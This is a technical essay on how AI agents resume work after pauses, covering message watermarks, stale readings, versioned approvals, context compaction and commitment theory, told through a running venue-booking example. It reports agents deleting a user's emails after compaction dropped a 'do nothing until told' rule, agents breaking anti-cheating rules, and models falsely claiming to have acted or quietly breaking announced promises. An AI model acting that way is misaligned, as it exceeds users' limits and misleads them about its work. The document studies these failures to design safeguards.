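After a crash, even an agent's record of its own actions can be wrong. Khan (2026) tested five agent frameworks in *Resume Means Resume* and found that no two behaved the same way. LangGraph 1.2.9 repeated completed work after a crash but not after a pause for approval. CrewAI 1.15.2 repeated a completed step, contrary to its checkpoint documentation. Its saved state then showed the correct total, so if the step had charged a card, the second charge would have appeared only on the card statement. An agent resuming after a crash should therefore check the mail account or booking system before repeating a step.

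### Catching up on messages

To find out what it missed, the agent needs a watermark, which marks the last message it is known to have processed. Let $w$ be the time of that message, $t$ the time the agent wakes, and $L$ the longest period the runtime can replay. The runtime then fetches every message in the window

$$\big(\max(w,\; t-L),\; t\,\big].$$

If $w$ is earlier than $t-L$, the messages between those two times are missing, and the runtime has to notice this.

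The North Hall agent has a watermark of Monday at 9:10 and resumes on Wednesday at 9:00. With a 24-hour limit, the window starts on Tuesday at 9:00 and happens to include all four later messages. With a 12-hour limit, it includes only Ben's approval. Limiting the number of messages can be worse. A limit of two would include only Dana's "14 May works for me" and Ben's "Approved", which together look like agreement to Monday's plan.

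Services built for live connections can have very short time limits for recovering missed messages. According to Ably's *Reconnection and recovery*, the messaging service delivers everything a client missed, in order, if the client reconnects within about two minutes. After a longer break, the client may have to detect that it has lost continuity. This is enough for a brief loss of signal, but not for a two-day pause. When the gap is too long, the agent should reread the thread from the chat platform's own history.

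The runtime also has to avoid processing a message twice. It is safer to move the watermark after the agent has handled a message, provided that the runtime keeps the identifiers of handled messages and skips any it recognises. A crash between the two steps then makes the message arrive again, whereas moving the watermark first would lose it. The runtime can also start the window a few minutes before the watermark to catch messages that the platform delivered late, since it will skip any it has already handled.

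Identifiers don't fully solve the problem, because the agent may crash after sending an email but before the runtime records that it handled the request. *Loop Engineering* (Pang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents at the design company MewDesign that are built to handle such crashes. Their software is designed on the assumption that any step may run more than once, and it looks for an existing result before writing a new one.

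After a pause, an agent needs to read more than the messages that mention it. Nous Research publishes sample settings that connect its Hermes agent to Buzz, a group chat service. With these settings, the agent checks for new messages every four seconds but responds in channels only when someone addresses it. In new Buzz setups, OpenClaw accepts messages from room members even when they don't address it. Answering only when mentioned is a sensible way to keep an agent quiet, but reading only mentions after a pause would fail in the North Hall thread. Chen, Ana and Dana were writing to each other, so a search for missed mentions would find neither the new capacity nor the new date.

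### Refreshing what the agent has already read

An agent can use a watermark to find new messages, but not to detect changes to old messages or to files and web pages it read before the pause. Concord, a system Liu and colleagues built to repair stale readings, works in three steps.

1. **Register.** When a tool returns something, Concord records where it came from, which version it was and which part of the source the agent read.
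2. **Invalidate.** When a source changes, Concord looks up every reading that came from it. For a file, it marks a reading as stale only if the edit overlaps the lines that the agent read.
3. **Reconcile.** Concord then updates the reading, adds a warning, removes it from the context or makes the agent read the source again, depending on the developer's settings.

Liu and colleagues tested Concord on 40 questions whose answers depended on facts in local files. Before each test, they changed a fact such as a date or a name. After the agent had read the false version, they restored the true one and counted how often the agent gave the true answer. They compared Concord with three simpler methods. One left old readings in place, one added an alert that a file had changed, and one made the agent look at the differences before answering.

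| Method | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Tokens used by GLM 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old readings left in place | 20 | 15 | 24 | 409,000 |
| Alert | 26 | 23 | 31 | 431,000 |
| Required look at the differences | 36 | 31 | 38 | 663,000 |
| Concord | 40 | 40 | 40 | 390,000 |

The alert worked mainly when it led the agent to reread the file. GLM 5.2 was correct in 17 of the 18 cases where it reread a file after an alert, but in only 6 of the 22 where it didn't. The runtime should therefore fetch the changed messages itself or require the resumed agent to do so, rather than only telling the agent that the thread has changed.

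Concord's perfect score comes from favourable conditions. The test had only 40 tasks, the researchers made all the changes themselves, and the files to watch were known in advance. The tested version detects only edits made through one tool, so it would miss a colleague's change in an ordinary text editor.

For a chat thread, the runtime would also have to store the identifier, text and last edit time of each message that a pending step depends on. Chat platforms can notify the runtime of edits and deletions, but it may miss these notices while offline, so on resuming it should fetch the messages again by identifier and compare the text. If the text differs, someone has edited the message. If the message is gone, someone has probably deleted it, though the agent may also have lost access to the channel.

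Concord's rule for small edits would cause trouble here. If an edit changes only a few words, Concord replaces the old text in the context and treats the reading as valid. Liu and colleagues describe notifying the agent only about larger changes. Suppose Chen had edited Monday's message from 200 to 120 instead of posting a correction. The context would then show the correct capacity alongside the model's promise to book the hall, but not that the model made the promise when the message said 200. A better replacement would read "North Hall holds 120 (edited Tuesday 10:00, previously 200)".

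A deletion is harder to interpret, since Chen might delete a message because it was wrong, duplicated or in the wrong channel. The agent should mark the figure as unconfirmed and ask, if anything it is about to do depends on it.

### Approvals that arrive late

If Ben posts an approval in the thread, a runtime that only waits for one will resume, even though he may have been approving Monday's plan. Before continuing, the agent has to establish which proposal he approved and whether it still stands.

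Pang and colleagues handle this by treating each approval as a receipt for one exact version of the work. The receipt records who gave it, what action and target it covers, which version it applies to, when it was issued and whether an agent has already used it. In simplified form, an approval $a$ is usable at time $t$ only if

$$\text{entitled}(a)\ \land\ v_a = v_t\ \land\ t < e_a\ \land\ \neg\,\text{used}(a).$$

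Here $v_a$ is the version that the person approved, $v_t$ is the current version and $e_a$ is the time when the approval expires.

In a case reported by one company's own staff, records showed at 14:16 that an approved version of some code had passed its tests. At 14:59, a review led to a new version, which cancelled both the approval and the test results. About an hour later, another agent stopped work because the available checks still belonged to an earlier state. This single episode shows that the method can work, but not how often it fails. The rule also required exact wording, which few people would accept in a team chat. The software had earlier rejected a reply that contained text besides the approval phrase, then waited two more hours for an exact one.

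Plans in a thread usually lack the version numbers that code has, but the runtime can add them by numbering each proposal. Monday's plan for North Hall on 14 May is version 1, and Ana's change of date to 21 May makes it version 2. The runtime has to label Ben's approval with the number of the proposal he was answering. If it used the number that was current when his message arrived, it would treat his approval of Monday's plan as permission to book 21 May. If Ben replied directly to Monday's message, his approval applies to version 1 and no longer counts. If he just wrote "Approved" in the thread, the agent can't tell which version he meant and should ask him.

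The developer also has to decide which details create a new version when they change. If every detail counts, Ben has to approve the cost again whenever Dana changes her mind about coming. If only the price counts, his approval carries over to a different hall at the same price. For a cost approval, a reasonable choice is the hall, the date, the number of guests and the price.

An approval can also become unusable even though the proposal hasn't changed. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) gives the example of a company that approves payment of an invoice and then blocks the vendor, so the payment should no longer go through. *Beyond Approved Actions* therefore ties each approval to the current state of the task as well as to the plan's version and an expiry time. Chen's correction is a similar case. Even if Ana had kept 14 May, the agent should not have used Ben's approval to book a hall that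 was too small.

An expiry time protects against changes that nobody posts, such as a venue raising its prices. But no single time limit suits every decision. *Approved Too Late* (2026) rechecked decisions in five simulated systems after the same delay and found that between 5.3% and 48.4% had changed, depending on the system. An approval for a room with a fixed rate could last a week, while one for a flight might last an hour. In both cases the agent still needs to check the version.

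The last condition, that an approval works only once, matters when several processes can wake the agent. Khan had two processes resume the same LangGraph approval at the same moment, and the approved action ran twice in all ten trials. Requiring each process to claim the approval in shared storage before it acts prevents this, because only one claim can succeed.

Khan also found that when LangGraph 1.2.9 received a yes and then a no for the same saved approval request, it stored the no but returned the result of the yes, without an error. If Ben followed "Approved" with "Sorry, no, that's too expensive", a runtime that passed on his second message as another answer to the same request could ignore it. The runtime should deliver the refusal as a new message, which can stop the booking or, if the agent has already made it, lead to a cancellation.

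### Instructions lost when the history is shortened

A resumed agent may also have lost part of its original instructions. When a history grows too long for the model, many runtimes replace it with a summary, a step developers call compaction. This can happen in the middle of a run as well as before a pause, and the agent then depends on what the summary kept.

The widely reported deletion of emails in February 2026, described in the previous section, happened to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta. According to Yue's post, which Willison reproduced, Yue had asked the OpenClaw agent to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until told. This had worked on a small test inbox, but Yue's real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, during which, Yue wrote, the agent "lost my original instruction".

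That explanation is Yue's own, and it may be incomplete. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had earlier tried to remove every instruction telling the agent to be proactive, and may have missed some. How much the agent deleted is also unclear. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes an attempt to delete emails, while Yue wrote of watching the agent "speedrun deleting" the inbox.

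An experiment has since shown that compaction can cause this behaviour. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on the open model gpt-oss-120b a similar inbox and the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions. After compaction, it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 when it received a message such as "continue". It did so in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary had kept the instruction and in 28 of the 75 where the instruction was missing. *Governance Decay* (2026) found almost the same pattern with other models and rules. Agents broke a rule in 38% of cases when the summary had dropped it and in none when the summary had kept it.

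Stronger models lose instructions too. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on long programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, about one rule was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. In real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as they dropped descriptions of what to build. Yet compacting more often did not measurably change the scores of the two models with the largest context windows. The agents could recover their progress by rereading their files, but the rules existed only in the context, so an agent that completes its task well may still have lost them.

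After a pause, an agent in a group thread can reread many of its instructions. Suppose Ana asked it to book North Hall once Ben approved the cost. A summary might shorten this to "book North Hall", but the agent can recover the condition by rereading her message. It can't reread an instruction from a private chat unless the runtime saved it.

Summaries can also add instructions that nobody gave. In an example from *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026), a user asks an agent to send a friend the film titles that friend had requested. The summarizing model records the next step as sending the list of films. The agent then sends every title it has found, including ones the friend never asked for, because it can't tell this invented step from an established fact. Most of the 29 summary prompts examined in the paper ask for decisions and next steps, so the risk is not limited to one product.

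The most effective remedy in these studies is to keep standing instructions outside the summary. Wang and colleagues built software that extracts them from the conversation and adds them back after each compaction. It preserved over 90% of them, while ordinary summaries preserved 17% on average. Asking the summarising model to look out for such instructions helped less, and the model still kept under 40% of them on long chat histories.

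A model may not follow an instruction even when it is in the context. When Wang and colleagues restated the rule right after compaction in the inbox test, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. For actions that are hard to undo, the runtime should enforce the rule, for example by blocking the delete command until the user approves it.

### A procedure for resuming

The following order combines these methods. No study has tested it as a whole.

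1. Load the checkpoint, but hold any pending tool call. Use the checkpoint to find out what the agent did and promised before the pause.
2. If the agent stopped unexpectedly, check the mail account, calendar or booking system to see whether its last action took effect.
3. Load the standing instructions in their original wording, from the thread or from separate storage.
4. Fetch every message since the watermark, whether or not it mentions the agent. If the gap is longer than the runtime can replay, reread the whole thread.
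5. Fetch again the older messages, files and web pages that the next steps depend on, and look for edits and deletions.
6. Update the state table in the order in which people wrote. The message that woke the agent is one entry among the others, even if the runtime delivered it first.
7. Match any approval to the proposal it answered. Check that the proposal is still current, that the approval hasn't expired and that no other process has used it.
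8. Decide whether to run, change or drop each pending step, and ask the group where the answer is unclear.
9. Save a new checkpoint, and move the watermark to the last message the agent has handled.

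## Making, updating and dropping commitments

Before the North Hall agent runs, changes or drops a pending step, it has to work out the current status of the two promises it made on Monday. Computer scientists studied this kind of question in the 1990s and 2000s, when agents were simpler programs that exchanged messages in fixed formats. Much of their work also applies to agents in group threads.

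### What a commitment is

Munindar Singh and colleagues write a commitment as

$$C(\text{debtor},\ \text{creditor},\ \text{condition},\ \text{result}).$$

In a commitment, a debtor owes a creditor a result if a condition comes true. *Multiagent Commitment Alignment* (Chopra and Singh, 2009) gives the example of a bookseller, Bookie, who offers Alice a book for 12 dollars. Bookie is the debtor, Alice is the creditor, her payment is the condition and delivery of the book is the result.

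Singh (2008), in *Semantical Considerations on Dialectical and Practical Commitments*, calls this a practical commitment. A person who takes a position on a fact instead makes a dialectical commitment, as Chen did by writing that North Hall holds 200. Singh (1999), in *An Ontology for Commitments in Multiagent Systems*, argues that a commitment's existence depends on the world, not on what any agent has in mind. An agent therefore remains bound by a promise it has lost because the runtime shortened its history.

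Six operations act on a commitment.

| Operation | Who performs it | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create | Debtor | The commitment begins | The agent promises to book the hall |
| Discharge | Usually the debtor | The result comes true, which satisfies the commitment | The agent books the hall |
| Cancel | Debtor | The commitment ends | The agent writes that it won't book the hall |
| Release | Creditor | The commitment ends | Ana writes that she no longer needs the hall |
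| Delegate | Debtor | Someone else becomes the debtor | The agent hands the booking to a second agent |
| Assign | Creditor | Someone else becomes the creditor | Ana hands the launch over to Dana |

When the condition comes true, the commitment is "detached", meaning that the debtor now owes the result unconditionally. In the life cycle in *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning*, a debtor who cancels before that point only ends the commitment, but one who cancels afterwards violates it.

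An agent that delegates a commitment still has to check the work. According to Singh's lecture slides, *Service-Oriented Computing* (2019), the original debtor remains ultimately responsible. In Chopra and Singh's scheme, the new debtor must also send its own promise to the creditor, so a second agent that took over the booking would have to write to Ana.

### What happened to the agent's two promises

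The agent's promises to Ana on Monday were

$$C_1 = C(\text{agent},\ \text{Ana},\ \text{Ben approves the cost},\ \text{North Hall is booked for 14 May})$$

$$C_2 = C(\text{agent},\ \text{Ana},\ \text{it is Wednesday noon},\ \text{invitations for 14 May are out}).$$

| Event | Booking ($C_1$) | Invitations ($C_2$) |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 9:10: the agent promises | Created | Created |
| Tuesday 10:00: Chen corrects the capacity | Still in force, but the hall is too small | Still in force, but they would name the wrong hall |
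| Tuesday 11:00: Ana moves the launch | Ana implicitly releases the agent | Ana implicitly releases the agent |
| Tuesday 11:20: Dana accepts 14 May | No effect | No effect |
| Wednesday 9:00: Ben writes "Approved" | The condition appears to come true, but Ana no longer wants this booking | No effect |
| Wednesday noon | No effect | The condition comes true, but Ana no longer wants these invitations |

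Chen's correction gives the agent a reason to reconsider but doesn't end either commitment, because Chen is neither debtor nor creditor. Ana is the creditor, so she can release the agent. Her moving the launch to 21 May implies that she no longer wants a room for it on 14 May, even though she didn't write "don't book the hall".

The condition in $C_1$ doesn't mention the capacity or require the date to stay the same, so a program that only matched events to conditions would still book the hall on Wednesday.

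None of the six operations changes a commitment. To move the booking to 21 May, the agent and Ana have to end the old commitment and create a new one. Ana may assume that the agent's promise applies to the new date, although the agent has promised nothing for 21 May. So once Ana has chosen a hall that fits, the agent should write out the new promise in full.

### When to drop a promise and whom to tell

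Singh notes that AI researchers had earlier used "commitment" for a single agent's attachment to a belief or a plan. Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), studied when such an agent may give up a goal. They call a goal persistent if the agent keeps it until it has one of a few specific reasons to drop it. In the version given by Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, agent $x$ has a persistent goal $p$, for a reason $q$, when

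$$\text{BEL}(x, \neg p)\ \land\ \text{GOAL}(x, \Diamond p)\ \land\ \text{UNTIL}\big(\text{BEL}(x,p) \lor \text{BEL}(x,\Box\neg p) \lor \text{BEL}(x,\neg q),\ \text{GOAL}(x,\Diamond p)\big).$$

Here $\Diamond p$ means that $p$ will be true at some point, and $\Box\neg p$ means that it never will be. In words, the agent believes that $p$ is not yet true and wants it to become true. It keeps wanting this until it believes that $p$ has been achieved, that $p$ is impossible, or that $q$, the reason for wanting $p$, no longer holds. For the booking, $p$ is a reservation at North Hall for 14 May and $q$ is Ana's plan to hold the launch there that day. Her new date makes $q$ false. But the definition refers to the agent's beliefs, so an agent that hasn't read Tuesday's messages follows the rule correctly when it books the hall.

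Dropping a goal for a good reason can still leave other people stranded. Levesque and colleagues imagine two drivers, A and B, with A leading until B knows the way home. If each has only a personal intention to do this, A may realise that he doesn't know where B lives and speed away. A may also leave B behind through a misunderstanding, for example if B pulls over with car trouble and A concludes that B now knows the way.

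Levesque and colleagues therefore add a duty to inform. A team member who privately discovers that a joint goal has been achieved or is impossible must stop pursuing it, but takes on a new goal of making this mutually believed, meaning that everyone believes it, believes that the others believe it, and so on. Cohen and Levesque extended the duty to goals that have become irrelevant, and in *Teamwork* (1991) they argue that informing the others protects the team against certain failures and misunderstandings. By this standard, an agent that read Tuesday's messages and quietly dropped the booking would have been right to stop but should also have told the group, since Ana might still think it was looking for a hall.

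Jennings's *Commitments and conventions* (1993) criticises these definitions for building one fixed set of rules into the meaning of commitment. It separates a commitment from its convention, the rules for when to reconsider it and what to do then, so that a developer can change the convention without changing what a commitment is.

One of his sample conventions is meant for groups that can't exchange many messages. When an agent drops a commitment as impossible or pointless, it informs everyone whose work strongly depends on it, meaning their task can't succeed without it. If the commitment only makes their task easier, the dependence is weak, and the agent informs them only if communication isn't overloaded. In the North Hall thread, Ana's launch needs a hall, and Ben has approved a cost that may no longer apply, so the agent should tell both of them. Chen has no task that depends on the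 booking and doesn't need a separate message.

Jennings adds that the people involved should ideally know which convention applies. The agent could state the convention when it makes the promise: "I'll book North Hall once Ben approves, and I'll post here if the date, price or capacity changes first."

### How often to reconsider

An agent that reviews every promise at every step gets little done, but one that never reviews them may finish work that nobody needs. Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, measured this trade-off in a simulation. An agent moved around a grid with obstacles and scored points by reaching holes that appeared and disappeared. The grid kept changing while the agent planned its route. A bold agent carried out its whole plan before making another, a cautious one replanned after every step, and a third kind fell in between. Kinny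 and Georgeff varied how fast the grid changed and how long planning took, and compared each agent's score with the maximum available.

All the agents did worse as the grid changed faster. When planning was slow, the bold agent did better because the cautious one spent so much time planning. When planning was quick and the grid changed fast, the cautious agent did better because it noticed sooner that its target had disappeared or that a better one had appeared. Jennings's summary, that bold agents did best in all cases, therefore overstates the result. Kinny and Georgeff also found that a bold agent improved if it replanned when its target disappeared.

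That last result is the most useful one for a thread, which may be silent for hours and then change completely in one message. Reconsidering at fixed intervals would waste most of the checks, so the agent can instead review a promise when a message changes something the promise depends on. It should also check just before it acts, even if nothing seems to have changed. The simulation is no guide to this final check, because an agent that ran to a vanished hole lost only time, whereas a wrong booking costs money and may be hard to undo.

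### When messages cross

Even agents that follow the same rules can disagree about what they owe each other. Suppose Bookie withdraws the offer of the book while Alice's payment is on its way. Each sees the other's message only after sending their own, so Alice concludes that Bookie owes her the book, while Bookie concludes that she paid too late.

Chopra and Singh call two parties aligned if, whenever the creditor concludes that a commitment holds, the debtor does too. If only the debtor believes a commitment holds, there is no harm, because nobody is disappointed. They find no fundamental reason to favour either Alice or Bookie, so the two must agree in advance whether Alice's payment overrides Bookie's withdrawal or the reverse. If the payment takes priority, Bookie has to renew the promise on receiving it. If the withdrawal takes priority, Alice has to release Bookie when she sees it.

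The same thing could happen if the agent withdrew its promise to book North Hall while Ben was typing "Approved". For bookings and payments, the withdrawal should take precedence over the approval, because making a late booking is usually easier than undoing a wrong one.

Two of Chopra and Singh's other rules help in a thread. The first is that a creditor who learns that the condition has come true must tell the debtor, and a debtor who learns that the result has come true must tell the creditor. The second is that repeating a promise doesn't revive a commitment that has already ended, so a runtime that delivered Monday's messages again on Wednesday would not revive the old booking. Anyone who wants the same deal again has to mark it as new, for example with a new number.

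Chopra and Singh prove that their rules keep all parties aligned once every message has arrived and everyone has sent the required notices. The proof assumes that no message gets lost and that messages from one sender to one recipient arrive in order. Some agent runtimes don't meet these assumptions because they drop or shorten waiting messages. In *Generalized Commitment Alignment*, Chopra and Singh (2015) write that their earlier approach has shortcomings that limit its use in practice.

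### What acknowledgements can achieve

When messages may get lost, no number of acknowledgements gives a group certainty. In the standard illustration, two generals will win only if they attack together, and they communicate by a messenger whom the enemy may capture. General A proposes an attack at dawn. B receives the message, but A doesn't know that, so B sends a confirmation. B doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived, so A must acknowledge the confirmation, and so on.

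No fixed number of messages is enough. If one were, the sender of the last message would have to attack without knowing whether it arrived, so the plan would also have to work without that message. The same reasoning removes each earlier message, until the generals are attacking without having exchanged any.

Halpern and Moses, in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, prove that a coordinated attack requires common knowledge, meaning that both generals know of the attack, know that the other knows, and so on without end. As *Common knowledge revisited* explains, they also show that if delivery isn't guaranteed, a fact can become common knowledge only if it would have done so without any communication. Guaranteed delivery doesn't solve the problem if messages can take any length of time, because a sender who has heard nothing can't rule out that the message is still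 on its way. This is a problem for the duty to inform, which ends only with mutual belief. Levesque and colleagues assume for simplicity that a team can always reach mutual belief.

The North Hall agent needs much less, because booking a hall doesn't require several people to act at the same moment. If it posts the new plan and Ana answers "Yes, 21 May for 150", the agent knows that Ana has seen it. Ana may not know that the agent has read her answer, but the booking doesn't depend on that, and a confirmation from the agent would tell her. The agent should ask for an acknowledgement from each person whose next step depends on a change, and choose a safe default in case none comes, which for the invitations means holding them.

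Chopra and Singh object to requiring the creditor's approval before a debtor's cancellation takes effect, because agents should be free to change their own commitments. An acknowledgement that shows only that Ana has read a message avoids this problem, because the agent can stop the invitations at once and wait for her reply afterwards.

### The Coordinator and its critics

The Coordinator, an email program from the 1980s, asked people to make their commitments explicit. Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores based it on the theory of speech acts, which treats requests and promises as actions that people perform by speaking. Users started a conversation by choosing a type of message, such as a request or an offer. They could answer a request with a promise, a refusal or a counter-offer. The program tracked due dates and open conversations. In Winograd and Flores's model, a request is finished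 when the person who made it declares that they are satisfied, not when someone reports that the work is done.

Suchman (1994) objected in *Do Categories Have Politics?* that such a system carries an agenda of discipline and control over people at work. People often leave it open whether a remark is a promise and settle what it meant as the conversation goes on. A menu makes them decide at once, in categories someone else chose, and creates a record that others can use against them.

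Winograd replied in *Categories, Disciplines, and Social Coordination* (1994) that large organisations, whose members may never meet, need some explicit shared structure to coordinate their work. He accepted that designers can impose categories badly and argued for developing them with the people who have to use them.

An agent that infers commitments from ordinary messages saves people from choosing a label from a menu, but Suchman worried more about control than about that effort. Inference is worse in one respect, because a Coordinator user could see the label on a message and pick another, while someone who writes "I'll try to look at it this week" may never learn that an agent has recorded a promise with a Friday deadline. If the agent then reports to a manager that the work is late, the person will appear to have broken a promise they didn't make.

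Winograd's reply suggests a partial remedy, letting the people in the thread see and correct the record. The agent can hold itself strictly to its own promises, since it chose the words. It should keep other people's exact wording and ask before setting a deadline or sending a reminder. For example, it shouldn't record Dana's "14 May works for me" as a promise to attend.

### How language-model agents handle promises

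Few tests from 2025 and 2026 examine the promises of language-model agents directly. Some agents make promises they have no means of keeping. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave models 293 requests such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning". With no tools and no information about their runtime, four open models of 8 to 14 billion parameters promised later action that nothing could carry out, or claimed to have already done something, in 45.9% of responses. Most of these failures were promises. The model that judged the responses flagged too many, but the rate would still be at least 31.5% if every disputed case were harmless. GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model, failed in 4.4% of responses, though it was also the judge.

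A scheduler lowered the open models' failure rate to 14.8%, but the models sometimes promised a reminder without setting one. Tang and colleagues tried three remedies, with these effects in percentage points.

| Remedy | Failures without tools | Failures with a scheduler | Wrong refusals with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| State what the runtime can do | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Also instruct the model to use the tool or decline | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
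| Check each reply and rewrite those that fail | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Rewriting worked best overall, but it removes the false promise without setting the reminder. Similarly, the North Hall agent promised to send invitations at noon, but if its runtime wakes it only when someone writes, the invitations won't go out on time. The agent should schedule the task in the same turn as it makes the promise.

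Models also break promises they could keep. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had nine frontier models announce a move in simple one-round games and then choose in private. The models departed from the announced move in about 56.6% of scenarios, and most of them did so without stating that they were breaking a promise. Players in a one-round game have no future dealings to protect, so this figure is weak evidence of how often an agent would break a promise to a colleague.

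*Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes the test closest to a group thread. In a simulated team chat, an agent promises one person to do something once a condition holds, such as booking a room when the agenda is final. Someone then tries to cancel. Only the person who received the promise, anyone that person has named to decide, and anyone the operator's policy authorises can release the agent. A manager can't do so by default.

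The figures below are percentages, first without a policy on who may cancel and then with one.

| Model | Dropped a promise nobody had cancelled | Acted despite a valid release | Dropped it without asking, on an unauthorised person's word | Acted on a bystander's "go ahead after all" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8 / 6 | 67 / 62 | 18 / 13 | 94 / 89 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 8 / 6 | 53 / 43 | 19 / 5 | 100 / 94 |
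| Llama-3.1-8B | 64 / 67 | 32 / 25 | 61 / 56 | 67 / 44 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 31 / 25 | 4 / 8 | 64 / 21 | 72 / 11 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 36 / 28 | 21 / 49 | 58 / 24 | 72 / 44 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17 / 17 | 0 / 0 | 28 / 1 | 8 / 0 |

Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma mostly lost track of cancellations. In one exchange, the model confirmed that it wouldn't book the room, then booked it a few turns later when the agenda became final. Qwen3.8-27B remembered cancellations but accepted them from almost anyone. A one-paragraph policy largely corrected this, because the model had lacked only a rule about whose cancellations to accept. The first column gives a baseline for some of these errors. Llama, for instance, dropped promises about as often when nobody had cancelled them.

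Models rarely told people about changes unless instructed to. Without a policy, each model told the requester that a named delegate had cancelled in at most 19% of runs. With a policy that included an instruction to do so, GPT-6.1 Sol told the requester in 88% of runs, up from zero. A convention like those Jennings describes can therefore work when written as a sentence in the agent's instructions, at least for a strong model.

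Wei and colleagues also had five of the models keep a written ledger of their promises. All but Llama then almost entirely stopped acting on promises they had been validly released from. Qwen3.5-9B's rate, for example, fell from 67% to 6%. But without the policy, the models recorded 42 to 85% of unauthorised cancellations as valid and then followed their mistaken notes. The ledger and the policy together gave the best results. GPT-6 Luna handled 83% of cases fully correctly with both, compared with 49% with the policy alone. The other four models gained 4 to 10 points, which could be due to chance.

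The ledger's contents also matter. When the researchers supplied a list showing only whom each promise was owed to, three of four models became more likely to act on a promise after being released from it, because the list still showed it as open. The chats were scripted, and most models ran without extended reasoning. The chats also cancelled promises entirely, so the results don't show whether an agent can revise one, as Ana's change of date requires.

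### A register of commitments

The agent can record its promises in a register alongside the state table, which holds what is true or agreed. Each entry in the register should list who owes what to whom, its status, and who changed that status, because a list of open promises alone can mislead the model. The entry also needs the events that should prompt the agent to review it. If a review is due at a particular time, the agent has to schedule it.

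The register below shows the entries for North Hall on Wednesday morning, after the agent has explained the problem in the thread and promised to give Ben the new cost. An entry marked "proposed" becomes a commitment only when the agent makes the promise. When a claim like Chen's capacity figure is withdrawn, the agent needs to recheck the entries that depend on it. The agent also needs to match Ben's approval to the plan he had read.

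| Debtor and creditor | Condition | Result | Status | Check again when | Tell about changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent to Ana | Ben approves the cost | North Hall booked for 14 May | Released by Ana on Tuesday at 11:00 (implied) | Ana answers the agent or returns to 14 May | Ana, Ben |
| Agent to Ana | Wednesday noon | Invitations for 14 May sent | Released by Ana on Tuesday at 11:00 (implied) | Before noon, to make sure no scheduled mailing remains | Ana |
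| Agent to Ben | Ana settles the hall and guest number | Ben has the new cost before any booking | Active; created by the agent on Wednesday | Ana replies, the venue changes its price, or Thursday at 9:00 if Ana hasn't replied | Ben |
| Agent to Ana | Ana picks a hall that fits and Ben approves its cost | That hall booked for 21 May | Proposed | The date, guest number, capacity or price changes, and just before booking | Ana, Ben |
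| Agent to Ana | The hall is booked and Ana confirms the details | Invitations for 21 May sent | Proposed | The booking changes, just before sending, and between batches | Ana, and any guests already invited |

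## Handling retracted claims and what was built on them

When Chen withdraws the capacity figure, the agent has to find everything in its records that depends on it. Deleting "North Hall holds 200" from its memory isn't enough, because Ana's choice of the hall, the agent's promise to book it and Ben's approval are in separate messages that don't repeat the number. Those messages would remain, and the agent would lose the fact that explains why Ana chose a hall that is too small.

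### Storing beliefs with their reasons

Doyle's *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979) describes a program component that records the reasons for beliefs, so that the program can make assumptions and revise them later. Doyle (1992), in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, gives a simplified version. Each belief is "in" if the program currently holds it and "out" if not. A reason consists of a list of beliefs $I$ that must be in, a list $O$ that must be out, and a conclusion $c$. If $N$ is the set of beliefs that are in, each reason requires that

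$$I \subseteq N \ \land\ N \cap O = \emptyset \ \Rightarrow\ c \in N.$$

The list $O$ lets a program assume something until it learns otherwise. For example, the agent can assume the launch is on 14 May because Ana said so, unless she has announced another date.

A belief that loses one reason stays in if an independent reason remains, and goes out when none does. Its support must also lead back to basic beliefs without going in a circle. Suppose the agent had posted a summary with Chen's figure, and Dana had read it and written "the hall takes 200". The agent could not then cite Dana's message in support of its summary. The figure would appear in three messages, but the other two would depend on Chen's and would lose their support if Chen retracted it.

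The table applies this scheme to the thread.

| Belief | Must be in | Must be out | After Chen's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Hall holds 200 | Chen's Monday message | Chen withdraws the figure | Out |
| There are 150 guests | Ana's Monday message | Ana changes the number | In |
| The guests fit in North Hall | Capacity of 200, 150 guests | | Out |
| North Hall is a suitable choice | The guests fit | | Out |
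| The agent should book it once Ben approves | The choice is suitable | Ana changes the date | Out |
| North Hall holds 120 | Chen's Tuesday message | Chen withdraws the figure | In |

Chen's withdrawal removes the capacity of 200 and the beliefs that depend on it. The guest count stays because it depends only on Ana's message. Ana chose North Hall herself, and the agent can't choose another hall for her, so it should treat her choice as open and ask whether she still wants it.

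Withdrawing a claim removes it without asserting its opposite. If Chen had written only "ignore my figure, I can't find where I got it", the agent would have had no capacity figure and no reason to think the hall too small. If the venue's website then gave the capacity as 180, that would have supported Ana's choice again.

In *The Ins and Outs of Reason Maintenance*, Doyle (1983) calls "truth maintenance" a deceptive name, because the system only makes beliefs fit the recorded reasons and doesn't keep them consistent in any important sense. It could accept two people's conflicting figures until something marked them as a contradiction. A separate routine would then look for an assumption to give up. That is reasonable when a program revises its own assumptions, but in a group thread the routine would be settling an argument between colleagues.

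Marking a belief as out also doesn't undo what the agent did because of it. If the agent has paid a deposit, someone still has to cancel the booking. The agent's records therefore need to link each claim to the beliefs, emails, posts and payments that relied on it.

### Changes that nobody states

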